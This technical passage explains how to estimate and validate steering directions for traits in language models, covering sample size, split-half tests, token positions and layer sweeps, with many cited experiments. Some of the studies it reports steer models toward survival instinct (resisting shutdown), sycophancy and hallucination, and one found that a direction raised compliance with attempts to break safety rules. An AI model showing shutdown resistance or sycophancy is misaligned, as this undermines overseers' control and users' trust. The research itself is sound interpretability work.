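Each answer's wording and details affect the average, so a direction computed from a limited number of answers differs somewhat from the one that unlimited answers would give. Collecting more answers shrinks this random error at a predictable rate. The number needed depends on how consistently the trait-showing answers differ from the contrasting ones, and that consistency varies a lot between traits.

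### How fast random error shrinks

Suppose a researcher has N independent pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same question. Let d be the difference between the two answers' activations, and let the true direction, v, be the mean of d over all the pairs the researcher could collect this way. The total variance of the differences is their average squared distance from v. Let r be this variance divided by |v|², which is the ratio of scatter to signal. In the earlier toy model, the differences (3, 1) and (1, 1) each lie one unit from their mean, (2, 1), whose squared length is 5, so r is 0.2. In a real model the differences scatter over thousands of dimensions, and r is usually larger.

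Averaging N independent differences divides the variance by N. The estimated direction is therefore v + e, where the error e has an average squared length of r|v|²/N. A random error in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v. The estimate still reaches a distance |v| along the true direction, but its total length grows to about |v|√(1 + r/N). The cosine is the ratio of these two lengths:

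expected cosine with the true direction ≈ 1/√(1 + r/N)

If r is 25, for example, the cosine is 0.53 with 10 pairs, 0.89 with 100 and 0.94 with 200. Going from 10 pairs to 100 reduces the estimate's error from 58 degrees to 27, and the next 100 pairs reduce it by only another 7. A cosine of 0.95 takes about nine pairs for every unit of r.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that variance falls in proportion to 1/N for concept vectors, which are closely related to trait directions. A concept vector contrasts examples of a concept, such as striped textures, with randomly chosen inputs. If the concept examples stay fixed and the vector is the difference of the two means, its total variance equals the variance of the random inputs divided by their number, so doubling the number halves the variance. Experiments with image, tabular and text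 models showed roughly this decline. The vectors also varied less when more concept examples were added.

A trait direction is the difference between the average for trait-showing answers and the average for contrasting ones, and both averages have sampling error. If the judge's filter leaves ten trait-showing answers and 500 contrasting ones, most of the error comes from the group of ten, and adding more contrasting answers will barely reduce it. Asking the same questions in both groups reduces the error because the questions' shared effects cancel.

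A steadier vector doesn't always give steadier scores. Wenkmann and Garreau also examined a score that measures the share of inputs for which a small move along the concept vector would favour a given class. In many settings, the score's variance fell at first and then levelled off, because inputs near the borderline kept moving in and out of that share. Averaging the score over several vectors, each from a separate sample, reduced the variance.

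### How quickly real directions settle

In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun measured how many pairs a direction needs before it stops changing. Braun tested layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. As in contrastive activation addition, the two sides of a pair differed only in the answer at the end. For each behaviour, Braun made a reference direction from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 at each size, and computed the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

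Directions for behaviours that were easier to steer settled with fewer pairs. Braun also reports the ratio of the individual differences' lengths to the length of their mean, which gives a rough value for r. The average squared length of a difference is (1 + r)|v|², and the lengths vary fairly little, so the squared ratio is about 1 + r. The ratio was near 2 for the most steerable behaviours, which makes r about 3, and above 4 for the least steerable, which makes r more than 15. A cosine of 0.95 would then take about 28 pairs for the most steerable behaviours and at least 139 for the least steerable.

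The test is slightly flattering, because each subset comes from the same 500 pairs as the reference and so shares some of its error. With n pairs in the subset, the expected cosine is

√((1 + r/500)/(1 + r/n))

For r = 25 and n = 100 this gives 0.92, while the expected cosine with the true direction is 0.89. The gap is small because the reference is large. With only 100 pairs in total and subsets of 50, the test would give 0.91, while the expected cosine with the true direction would be 0.82. A subset that included every pair would have a cosine of 1 with the reference, however noisy the direction was.

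The formula can also be used to correct a measured cosine. A measured cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies an r of about 24 and a true cosine of about 0.93. Most of Braun's behaviours had cosines at least that high. At the same r, the thesis's default of 250 pairs would give a true cosine of about 0.96.

Braun repeated the test with seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Formats with an instruction and no answer settled fastest, and for most behaviours ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference. One likely reason is that including the answer adds scatter, since the shift from "A" to "B" reverses when the trait-showing answer has the other letter. Another is that a repeated instruction has the same effect on every pair, so the effect of its wording stays in the average.

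Directions that settled faster did not steer better. No format clearly outperformed the others, and each moved between 29% and 43% of test examples the wrong way. All the tests used prompts without the extra instructions, which may have favoured directions made from similar prompts. Still, a behaviour that was hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others, so using more pairs or tidier ones probably would not have made it easier to steer.

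### Checking a direction with split halves

Researchers can avoid the flattering comparison by splitting their pairs into two halves that share nothing, making a direction from each, and computing the cosine between them. Each half has N/2 pairs and its own independent error, so the expected cosine is

c = 1/(1 + 2r/N)

This understates the quality of the full direction, because both halves are noisy and each is smaller than the whole. A standard correction gives the expected cosine between the full direction and the true one:

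√(2c/(1 + c))

With 200 pairs and r = 25, the halves should have a cosine of 0.80. The correction turns this into 0.94, which matches the earlier formula but doesn't require knowing r. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for correlations in brain recordings and describes the usual practice of averaging over many random splits so that the result doesn't depend on any one split.

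In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) checked the prediction on real activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a direction that separated 256 harmful requests from 256 harmless ones. Across six layers, the predicted split-half cosines ran from 0.978 to 0.994, and the measured ones were within 0.0008 of them. These cosines imply an r of about 0.8 to 2.8, so this direction needs far fewer examples than most of Braun's. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and any consistent difference in style between the collections would also make the direction look stable.

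The split-half cosine is also needed to tell whether two directions differ by more than sampling noise. Varshney compared directions from the original Qwen model with directions from compressed copies. For a copy with 4-bit weights, the cosine was 0.965. Directions from two halves of the data within that copy had a cosine of 0.980, with a spread of 0.005 between splits. The gap of 0.015 is larger than that spread, so the compression probably rotated the direction slightly.

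The same reasoning applies to the three "evil" directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted, whose cosines with one another were below 0.5. Suppose the description direction averages over 72 independent pairs and the dialogue direction over 14, as their pass rates would suggest if each started with 100 pairs. If r were 25 for both, noise alone would lower the expected cosine to 0.52, even if the true directions were identical. If r were 5, noise would lower it only to 0.83, and most of the disagreement would be real. A split-half test on each set of answers would distinguish these cases.

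### Why five prompts and 20 questions are not 100 independent pairs

The formulas so far assume that the pairs of answers are independent. In the standard pipeline, five prompt pairs and 20 questions give 100 pairs of answers, but each prompt pair is used for 20 of them and each question for five. If one prompt makes the model sarcastic as well as malicious, the sarcasm affects 20 of the 100 pairs in the average.

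To see the effect, write the difference for prompt pair j and question k as

d = v + a(j) + b(k) + e(j, k)

Here a(j) is the peculiarity of the prompt pair, b(k) is the way the question changes the contrast, and e(j, k) is everything else, including the randomness of the model's writing. The true direction v is now the average over all the prompts and questions that the researcher might reasonably have used. If A, B and E are the variances of the three parts, each divided by |v|², then J prompt pairs and K questions replace r/N with

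A/J + B/K + E/(J × K)

Adding questions shrinks the last two terms but leaves A/J unchanged. The table uses invented values, A = 4, B = 1 and E = 20, which sum to the r of 25 used above.

| Prompt pairs × questions | Pairs of answers | Error from prompts | Error from questions | Remaining error | Expected cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 5 × 40 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
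| 10 × 20 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| A new prompt pair and question every time | 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

With these numbers, the standard 100 pairs are equivalent to about 24 independent ones. Doubling the prompt pairs raises the cosine by 0.10, compared with 0.02 for doubling the questions. Even unlimited questions would leave it below 0.75. Using 20 prompt pairs with five questions each does almost as well as doubling the prompt pairs and needs half as many answers. If the questions varied more than the prompts, adding questions would help more than adding prompt pairs.

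Collecting several answers to the same prompt and question helps even less. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the original persona-vector recipe as using ten answers for each combination, or 1,000 on each side before filtering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also collect ten answers per prompt. Repetition averages out random variation between answers, but not the effects of the prompt, the question or their combination. In the 5 × 20 example, ten times as many answers would raise the cosine from 0.70 to 0.73 at most. *Representational Control* uses five prompt pairs, the same number as the original recipe, but only 12 questions and one answer per combination, which makes 60 answers on each side.

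Some studies use more varied instructions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 15 questions with each instruction and keeps about 200 answers per condition. The model always picks its most likely next token, so repeating a question under the same instruction would produce the same answer. Getting 200 different answers therefore requires more than a dozen instructions.

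The two halves of a split-half test need different prompt pairs and different questions. Suppose a researcher with the 5 × 20 design puts ten questions in each half but uses all five prompt pairs in both. Both halves then contain the same error from the prompts, so with the table's values their expected cosine is 0.78, which the correction turns into 0.94. The true figure is 0.70. Using different prompt pairs in each half reveals this error, and using different questions does the same for the error from the questions. Splitting five prompt pairs into two and three gives a very rough estimate, which is a practical reason to write more than five.

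### What more examples do for steering

Suppose a researcher steers with the raw estimated vector, v + e, and a coefficient α. The model's activation then moves by αv along the true direction and by αe in a random one. With fewer examples, the push towards the trait stays the same on average, but the sideways push grows. For r = 25, the sideways push is 1.6 times as long as the useful one with 10 pairs and half as long with 100. If sideways movement causes incoherent text, the researcher should be able to use a coefficient about three times as large with 100 pairs as with 10 before the text becomes incoherent.

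Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, forms of misalignment and impersonations of public figures. They varied the number of examples used for each direction and tried steering coefficients from 1 to 10. Directions from small sets worked best at low coefficients. Those from larger sets kept improving as the coefficient rose, and text quality collapsed at a higher coefficient than it did with small sets. They describe this as a general result, but show the detailed curve for only one persona, a vegan.

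The raw distance between the two group means shrank as Bas and Novak added examples, which fits the formula for the length of the estimate. For r = 25, a vector from 10 pairs is on average 1.87 times as long as the true one, and a vector from 100 pairs is 1.12 times as long. The same coefficient therefore moves the activation further when the vector comes from a small set, and the extra distance comes from noise. Scaling every vector to length 1 would make the distances equal, but a noisier vector would then push less towards the trait.

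Bas and Novak conclude that about ten examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise. Whether ten are enough depends on the behaviour. Ten pairs give an expected cosine of 0.88 when r = 3, as for the most steerable behaviours in Braun's test, but 0.53 when r = 25.

Other methods may need fewer examples. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) finds a set of several directions for a persona instead of one mean difference. Varying the number of samples from 10 to 350 had little effect on how strongly the persona showed or how stable the content was. Both are measures of behaviour, which can stay much the same while the vectors change, so ten samples may still be too few to estimate the directions precisely.

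Tests of data size should also adjust the coefficient for each size. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a test suite for steering methods, defines sample efficiency as the share of the full improvement that a method keeps with 6, 12, 36 or 72 examples instead of 144. It chooses one coefficient using all the examples and applies it at every size. A noisy direction from six examples might do badly at that coefficient but reasonably well at a lower one, so a low score can result from too large a coefficient.

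### Does a larger gap mean better steering?

Bas and Novak found no relationship across their 50 behaviours between the size of the gap separating positive from negative examples and how easily a behaviour could be steered, even though a small gap gives a short vector, which is harder to distinguish from noise. The correlation between the gap and the average trait score under steering was −0.045 (p = 0.756).

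However, the paper describes the gap in two ways. In one place, it is the mean difference in activations, which would be the length of the trait direction. In the list of statistical tests, it is the mean difference in trait expression between the examples, which sounds like a difference in the judge's scores. These are different quantities, since a judge can score two groups of answers very differently for malice even when their activations differ only a little.

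If the gap is the length of the vector, it could predict poorly for two reasons. First, a longer vector moves the activation further at the same coefficient. Bas and Novak found that trait scores rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, so a long vector may overshoot where a shorter one works well. Second, noise inflates the length. In a simulation by Varshney with 256 examples per group and 2,048 dimensions, true gaps of 3.0 and 0.5 were measured as 5.00 and 4.03, which reduced a sixfold ratio to about 1.2. Subtracting the expected contribution of noise from the squared length gave corrected gaps of 2.99 and 0.44.

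Braun found that separation predicts steering success when the gap is divided by the spread of the examples along the direction (d′), so Bas and Novak's result doesn't show that separation is irrelevant. The results may also differ because Braun tested steering on multiple-choice answers, while Bas and Novak tested it on free writing.

### A stable direction can still be wrong

All of these calculations measure distance from v, the direction that the researcher's prompts would give with unlimited data. If the prompts consistently introduce unwanted differences, v includes them, so more data won't remove them. Wenkmann and Garreau make the same distinction for concept vectors, where a larger set of examples reduces sampling noise but can still represent the concept badly.

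Stable directions can differ widely between Braun's prompt formats. Directions for the same behaviours, each made from 250 pairs, had average cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 between formats. Noise can't explain the lowest cosines, because even with r = 24, two directions from 250 independent pairs each should have a cosine of about 0.91 if they share the same true direction.

In the earlier example of rude answers that were also short, the direction had a cosine of 0.71 with pure rudeness. If r is 25, the expected cosine with rudeness is 0.38 with 10 pairs, 0.63 with 100 and 0.70 with 1,000. Adding more pairs cannot raise it above 0.71. A split-half test on the 1,000 pairs would still give a corrected cosine of 0.99, because both halves contain the same mixture of rudeness and brevity. For the same r, 100 pairs of rude and polite answers of equal length would give a higher expected cosine with rudeness,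 0.89.

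## Choosing which tokens to average over

The standard pipeline averages activations over all the tokens of an answer (the response average), but some studies use only the last prompt token or the last response token. Activations at these two positions contain different information because each depends only on the text up to that token.

### What each position can contain

Causal masking prevents attention from bringing in information from later tokens, so an activation can reflect later text only to the extent that the model has already prepared for it.

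The last prompt token comes after the system prompt and the question, and the model computes the first word of its answer there. Its activation can contain both the instruction and some preparation for the answer, but a trait that develops only as the model writes may be weak or missing. This token is the same in every example, usually a marker or a line break, so the vocabulary of the answers doesn't affect the subtraction, although the wording of the instruction still does.

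Averaging over only the answer's tokens doesn't fully remove the instruction's effect either. Han, Lim and colleagues (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, 2025) did this to make two directions for each of ten human values, such as benevolence and power. One came from answers written under a system prompt that asked for the value, and the other from answers written without such a prompt. The two directions partly overlapped. The part specific to the prompted direction made models comply more with instructions in general, even in attempts to get them to break their safety rules.

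Averaging over all response tokens preserves features that recur throughout the answer, such as a flattering tone, but dilutes a trait that appears in only one sentence. If 20 tokens of a 200-token answer shift by 3 units along some direction and the others don't shift, the average shifts by only 0.3. In practice the dilution is often milder, because later tokens can attend to the sentence that shows the trait, so their activations may shift too.

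The first tokens of a response may express the trait least. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of several steering vectors had been active while a model wrote a text. Its accuracy was close to chance on the earliest tokens, but on later tokens it approached the accuracy of a majority vote over the whole text. The cosine similarity between the activations and the active vector rose similarly. Leaving the first few tokens out of a response average might therefore give a clearer trait direction. However, these texts came from steering, and elicitation prompts may affect the opening words more strongly than steering does.

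The model uses the activation at the last response token to predict what comes next, which is normally the end of its turn. That requires little information about the trait, although the activation could in principle summarise the whole answer. The last token is also often a punctuation mark. If enthusiastic answers end in exclamation marks and the contrasting ones in full stops, that difference enters the direction at full strength, whereas in a 200-token average it would have a weight of 1/200. If the researcher limits the length of the answers, the last token of a long answer may fall mid-sentence.

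### "Last token" has several meanings

Papers use "last token" for different positions. In contrastive activation addition, it is the letter of a multiple-choice answer. In other papers, it is the end of the prompt or of a generated answer. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), it is the end of a sentence that the model reads but did not write, taken from 200 pairs per Big Five trait that are matched for length, topic and grammatical structure. A reader comparing two papers needs to know whether the text was a prompt, a sentence or an answer, and who wrote it.

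Even "last prompt token" is ambiguous because of chat templates, the fixed text that software puts around each message so that the model can tell the user's words from its own. In a typical template, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the prompt ends with a header that opens the assistant's turn, so the last prompt token is normally part of the template. In Qwen3 with thinking mode off, *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) identifies this token as the line break after an empty block reserved for reasoning. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for extraction.

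Extracting a vector just one template token earlier or later can matter a lot. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. Half of their prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the other half did not. Every prompt ended with the same four template tokens. The researchers extracted a vector at each of these four and measured the percentage of concepts for which steering succeeded.

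| Token read | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the header | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break (the last prompt token) | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
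| Best-attending token at each layer | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

All four tokens follow the same text, yet for fears the success rate ranges from 9.3% to 74.5%. No token is best for everything, since the one that works for fears is the worst for moods. The last row uses a rule that picks, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the prefix. This rule gives the best average, though for fears it does slightly worse than always using the opening marker.

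These vectors came from a trained predictor called a recursive feature machine, but Davarmanesh and colleagues report a similar pattern for the mean difference. The contrast was also between a prefix and no prefix, so the numbers may not carry over to paired system prompts. Still, if the last prompt token gives a weak direction, it is worth trying the neighbouring template tokens before concluding that steering towards the trait doesn't work.

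Template tokens can also end up in the other two positions. Depending on the code, the "last response token" may be the final full stop or the end marker after it. The response average may also include the end marker, which makes up 0.5% of an average over 200 tokens but 10% of an average over ten. When software processes several answers together, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, and an average that includes the filler is wrong.

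### A comparison of the three positions

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared all three positions on freely written answers. They studied five behaviours: myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later), corrigibility, hallucination (inventing facts), survival instinct (resisting shutdown) and sycophancy. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B each answered 128 training questions per behaviour, once with a system prompt to show the behaviour and once with a prompt to show its opposite. For sycophancy, the first prompt was to put being agreeable above being correct, and the second was to put honesty and accuracy above agreeing.

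The researchers then made three directions from this material. For the response average and the last response token, they ran the question and answer through the model without the system prompt. For the last prompt token, they ran the system prompt and question without the answer. They had to keep the system prompt here because the two prompts would otherwise be identical and their difference would be zero.

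They steered with each direction at every layer from 10 to 31, using coefficients from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 32 test questions. They discarded settings at which more than a few answers were not fluent. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, at the layer and coefficient that did best on separate validation questions. The unsteered column shows the average of three measurements of the same model.

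| Behaviour | Model | Unsteered | Response average | Last prompt token | Last response token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Gemma | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| | Llama | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| | Qwen | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | Gemma | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| | Llama | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| | Qwen | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | Gemma | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
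| | Llama | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Survival instinct | Gemma | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| | Llama | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| | Qwen | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| | Llama | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| | Qwen | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The last response token performed worst, with a mean score of 0.71, compared with 0.89 for the response average and 0.95 for the last prompt token. It was weakest on hallucination, where it raised Llama's score only from about 0.26 to 0.39, while both alternatives exceeded 0.95. Its directions also damaged the text more easily. For myopic reward in Llama, no coefficient gave acceptably fluent answers at eight of the 22 layers.

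The last prompt token scores higher than the response average overall only because of its results on survival instinct. On the other four behaviours, both have a mean score of 0.94. Some of the smaller gaps in the table are probably noise, since the three measurements of the same unsteered model differ by as much as 0.09. But the gaps on survival instinct are much larger and favour the last prompt token in all three models. In Qwen, the response average barely changes the score.

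The experiment changed the context along with the token position, so it doesn't show that position caused the gap. The system prompt was present for the last prompt token but not for the response average. The standard pipeline keeps the system prompt when it computes the response average, so the instruction can also affect the activations on the response tokens. Without the instruction, the model reprocesses a plea against shutdown with nothing in the context to explain it, which may change how it represents the plea. Computing the response average with the system prompt present would show how much of the gap comes from the missing context.

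Each behaviour also had only one pair of system prompts, so averaging doesn't remove the effects of their particular wording from any of the three directions. This matters most at the last prompt token, where the activations reflect the prompt without any answer to dilute its effect. Hundia and colleagues found that the two groups of training examples separated far more cleanly there than at the other positions. This is expected, since the same two system prompts and the same final token recur across the examples. The cleaner separation brought no overall gain in steering except for survival instinct.

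### Comparisons from other tasks

A few studies compare token positions on tasks other than steering towards a trait. Their results are only indirect evidence about trait directions, but they help explain when averaging over tokens should work better than using a single token.

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) made steering vectors by subtracting activations on English text from activations on the same text in another language. They used these vectors to help Llama 3.1 8B solve maths problems in 12 languages from worked examples in English. Average accuracy was 61.0% without steering, 65.9% with vectors averaged over all tokens and 59.9% with vectors from the last token. With 84 test questions per language, the all-token vectors gained about four correct answers over no steering and the last-token vectors lost about one. The all-token vectors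 did better than the last-token vectors in 11 languages and tied in the twelfth.

Kirtane and Huang attribute the last token's poor result to punctuation and other quirks of where a text ends. Another likely reason is that the maths texts end in a numerical answer, which is the same in both languages. Language also shows in nearly every word of a text, so this test favours averaging more than a test of most behavioural traits would.

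The best method can depend on the concept, even when the rest of the task stays the same. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of four models to detect environmental, social and governance content in sentences from company reports and news articles. They compared the last token, the mean and max pooling, which takes each dimension's largest value across all tokens. The last token gave the best accuracy for environmental sentences (95.1%), and max pooling did for social (92.2%) and governance sentences (86.4%).

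The mean did better at measuring how much of a text was about a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs and varied how many of the sentences were on the topic. Scores from the mean correlated with that number at 0.82 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever method had best detected single sentences. One strong token may be enough to detect a topic, but an average grows with the share of the text about it.

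The "last token" in that study ended a prompt that asked about the topic, so it is closer to a last prompt token than to a last response token. Accuracy also depended more on the prompt's wording with the last token than with the mean. Across seven wordings of the governance prompt, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points with the last token, depending on the model, and by 0.6 to 2.4 with the mean.

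Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions and recorded the activations at the first 128 tokens it wrote. They then tested whether captions of similar-looking images had similar activations by measuring agreement with a separate vision model. The average over the generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single token. The average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end.

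Causal masking explains the result for the prompt, because early tokens can't draw on the rest of the caption and including them dilutes the average. The generated tokens all come after the caption, and different parts of the generated text seem to contain different information about the scene. Combining its first, middle and final thirds did better than using any one third. Wang and colleagues measured how well activations represent meaning, mostly at the final layer, and did no steering. Their result is still a good reason not to extend a response average back into the prompt.

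### Weighting long and short answers

"Averaging over response tokens" can describe two calculations. The standard pipeline averages the tokens within each answer first, then averages the results, so every answer has the same weight. Han and colleagues give the formula for this version. The other calculation pools the tokens from all the answers and takes one mean, so every token has the same weight.

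Suppose a trait-showing group contains a 10-token answer whose activations average 4 along some direction and a 200-token answer whose activations average 1. Averaging within answers first gives

(4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5

while pooling the tokens gives

(10 × 4 + 200 × 1) / 210 ≈ 1.14

In the second calculation, the long answer has 95% of the weight. The two methods agree if all answers have the same length, or if length is unrelated to the activations. Neither condition is likely to hold for traits such as rudeness or verbosity.

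Pooling tokens also wastes data when a few answers are very long. If 90 answers have 50 tokens each and ten have 1,000 each, the ten long ones supply 69% of the tokens. Weighted this way, the 100 answers reduce random error about as well as 21 equally weighted ones, assuming each answer's mean is equally noisy. Tokens in the same answer share a topic, a prompt and a mood, so 1,000 of them provide much less information than 1,000 independent examples would.

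Equal weighting, however, counts a one-line reply as much as a full answer, even though the reply's mean comes from only a few opening tokens, where the trait may be weakest. A researcher could set a minimum length or average over the same stretch of every answer, such as tokens 10 to 100. Using the same stretch also helps when one group's answers are much longer than the other's. Otherwise, under either weighting, the subtraction compares mostly openings with mostly later text.

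### Whether a reasoning trace counts as part of the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 200, an average over both gives the reasoning 91% of the weight, so the direction mainly reflects how the model reasons.

The trace may also discuss the trait instead of showing it. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B in its thinking mode and found that it often began with phrases such as "Okay, the user wants". A model under a sycophancy prompt could easily write in its trace, in neutral prose, that it should flatter the user. The difference between its two sets of traces would then partly represent thinking about an instruction. Also, if the filter relies on a judge model that scores only the final answers, but the average includes the traces, most of the averaged text has not been filtered.

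In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) make directions for eight problem-solving roles, such as planner and verifier, from finished answers, leaving out the reasoning trace. They then project the activations at every step of the reasoning onto these directions to see which role is most active. This assumes that a direction means the same thing inside a trace as it does in a finished answer.

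The evidence for that assumption is weak. Herrmann and colleagues had another model label each paragraph of reasoning with the role it expressed, then checked how highly the projections ranked that role. For two of the four models, the projections did no better than ranking roles by how common they were. The lowest score came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only model not specially trained for reasoning, whose projections did about as well as a random ranking. The gap between answers and reasoning traces therefore can't fully explain the weak results.

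Someone who wants to steer or monitor the reasoning could compute a separate direction from the trace tokens and compare it with the direction from the answer tokens. The last prompt token also needs care in these models, because it comes before the trace and may be thousands of tokens from the answer.

### Matching the position to the use

Researchers can make a direction from one set of tokens and add it to another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tests four places to add a vector, all with mean-difference directions. The largest coefficient used for a Llama model was 3 when adding to every token of the prompt and answer, 5 for every prompt token, and 80 for either the last prompt token alone or the answer's tokens alone. For a Gemma model, the values were the same except that both 80s were 50. A coefficient therefore means little unless the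 study also reports where the vector was added.

For steering written answers, the response average is a sensible default. It did well on most behaviours in the comparison by Hundia and colleagues, and it comes from the same kind of tokens that steering usually changes. The last prompt token is also worth considering, particularly for traits like survival instinct where the response average works poorly. It takes less compute, because the model only has to read each prompt, not write an answer.

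Without generated answers, however, the judge has nothing to filter. A model that is about to refuse still has an activation at its last prompt token, so prompts it would refuse push the direction towards refusal unnoticed. Generating and scoring the answers anyway, then dropping the prompts whose answers failed, avoids this but gives up most of the saving from skipping generation.

The last response token might suit a trait that depends on the whole answer, such as self-contradiction, but results so far give little reason to choose it. In multiple-choice tests, the answer letter is the natural position because that one token is the whole behaviour.

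Only the last prompt token is available for predicting a trait before the model writes anything. When scoring finished answers, it is safer to read the direction at the same token position it was extracted from. Hundia and colleagues projected finished answers onto directions extracted from the last prompt token, and in most cases the sign of the projection did not indicate whether an answer showed the behaviour.

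## Choosing the layer for steering

The pipeline produces a trait direction at every layer, but steering usually adds only one of them, at the layer it came from. The choice of layer can determine whether steering works. Hundia and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards hallucination with directions from the last prompt token. With a suitable coefficient chosen for each layer, the hallucination score rose from 0.28 to 0.97 at the best layer but only to 0.44 at another.

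### Why depth matters

A vector added at one layer stays in the running sum through to the model's final output step, where it directly raises the scores of some next tokens and lowers the scores of others. It also changes what the remaining attention and MLP parts compute, including the information they pass on to later tokens.

When steering is applied near the end of the model, few layers remain to process the change, so its direct effect on word scores dominates. That may be enough to make a model write "Paris". But sycophancy affects which claims a model makes and how it argues for them, and raising the scores of the same few words at every token won't produce those changes.

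Steering at an early layer leaves many layers to process the change, but the model may not have represented the trait yet, so the difference between the two groups may mostly reflect vocabulary. The groups may still separate well. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and got over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

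Izawa and colleagues computed trait directions before and after each attention and MLP part to see how they change with depth. In Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), the direction in the residual stream changes gradually at first, turns sharply at the attention part of layer 20, and then stays nearly constant. In Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers), the turn comes at layer 14. All six traits they studied, including evil, sycophancy and humour, showed this pattern. A direction from well before the turn is therefore quite different from the one in the later layers.

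The best depth also depends on what the steering should change. Billa steered models towards a single next token, and this worked only at later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a "Paris" direction made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France" when applied at layer 22, but had no effect at layer 13. The common advice to steer at a middle layer suits traits better than single words.

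### The full sweep

The most direct way to find a good layer is to try them all. Extracting the directions takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives the activations at every layer. Steering takes much more, since the model has to generate a new set of answers for each combination of layer and coefficient.

The researcher steers at each layer with several coefficients, on questions not used to compute the direction. A judge scores the answers for the trait and for coherence. The researcher discards combinations of layer and coefficient that produce incoherent text, picks the remaining one with the highest trait score, and measures it again on a third set of questions.

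Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers with five coefficients, for 110 steered runs per behaviour. Without their fluency filter, the judge could have scored nonsense as hallucination, so a coefficient that broke the model could have looked successful.

The third set of questions is needed to score the chosen setting without bias, because the highest score in a large sweep is partly due to luck. If all 110 settings were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error of about 0.05, the highest score would exceed the true one by about 0.13 on average. In practice the bias is smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same questions and their errors are correlated.

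A coarse search reduces the number of layers to test. According to Izawa and colleagues, the original persona-vector study tested every fourth layer. It selected layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination, and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. These layers are close to the depths at which Izawa and colleagues later saw the directions turn. If neighbouring layers behave similarly, a researcher can test seven of 28 layers and then the three on either side of the best one, 13 in total.

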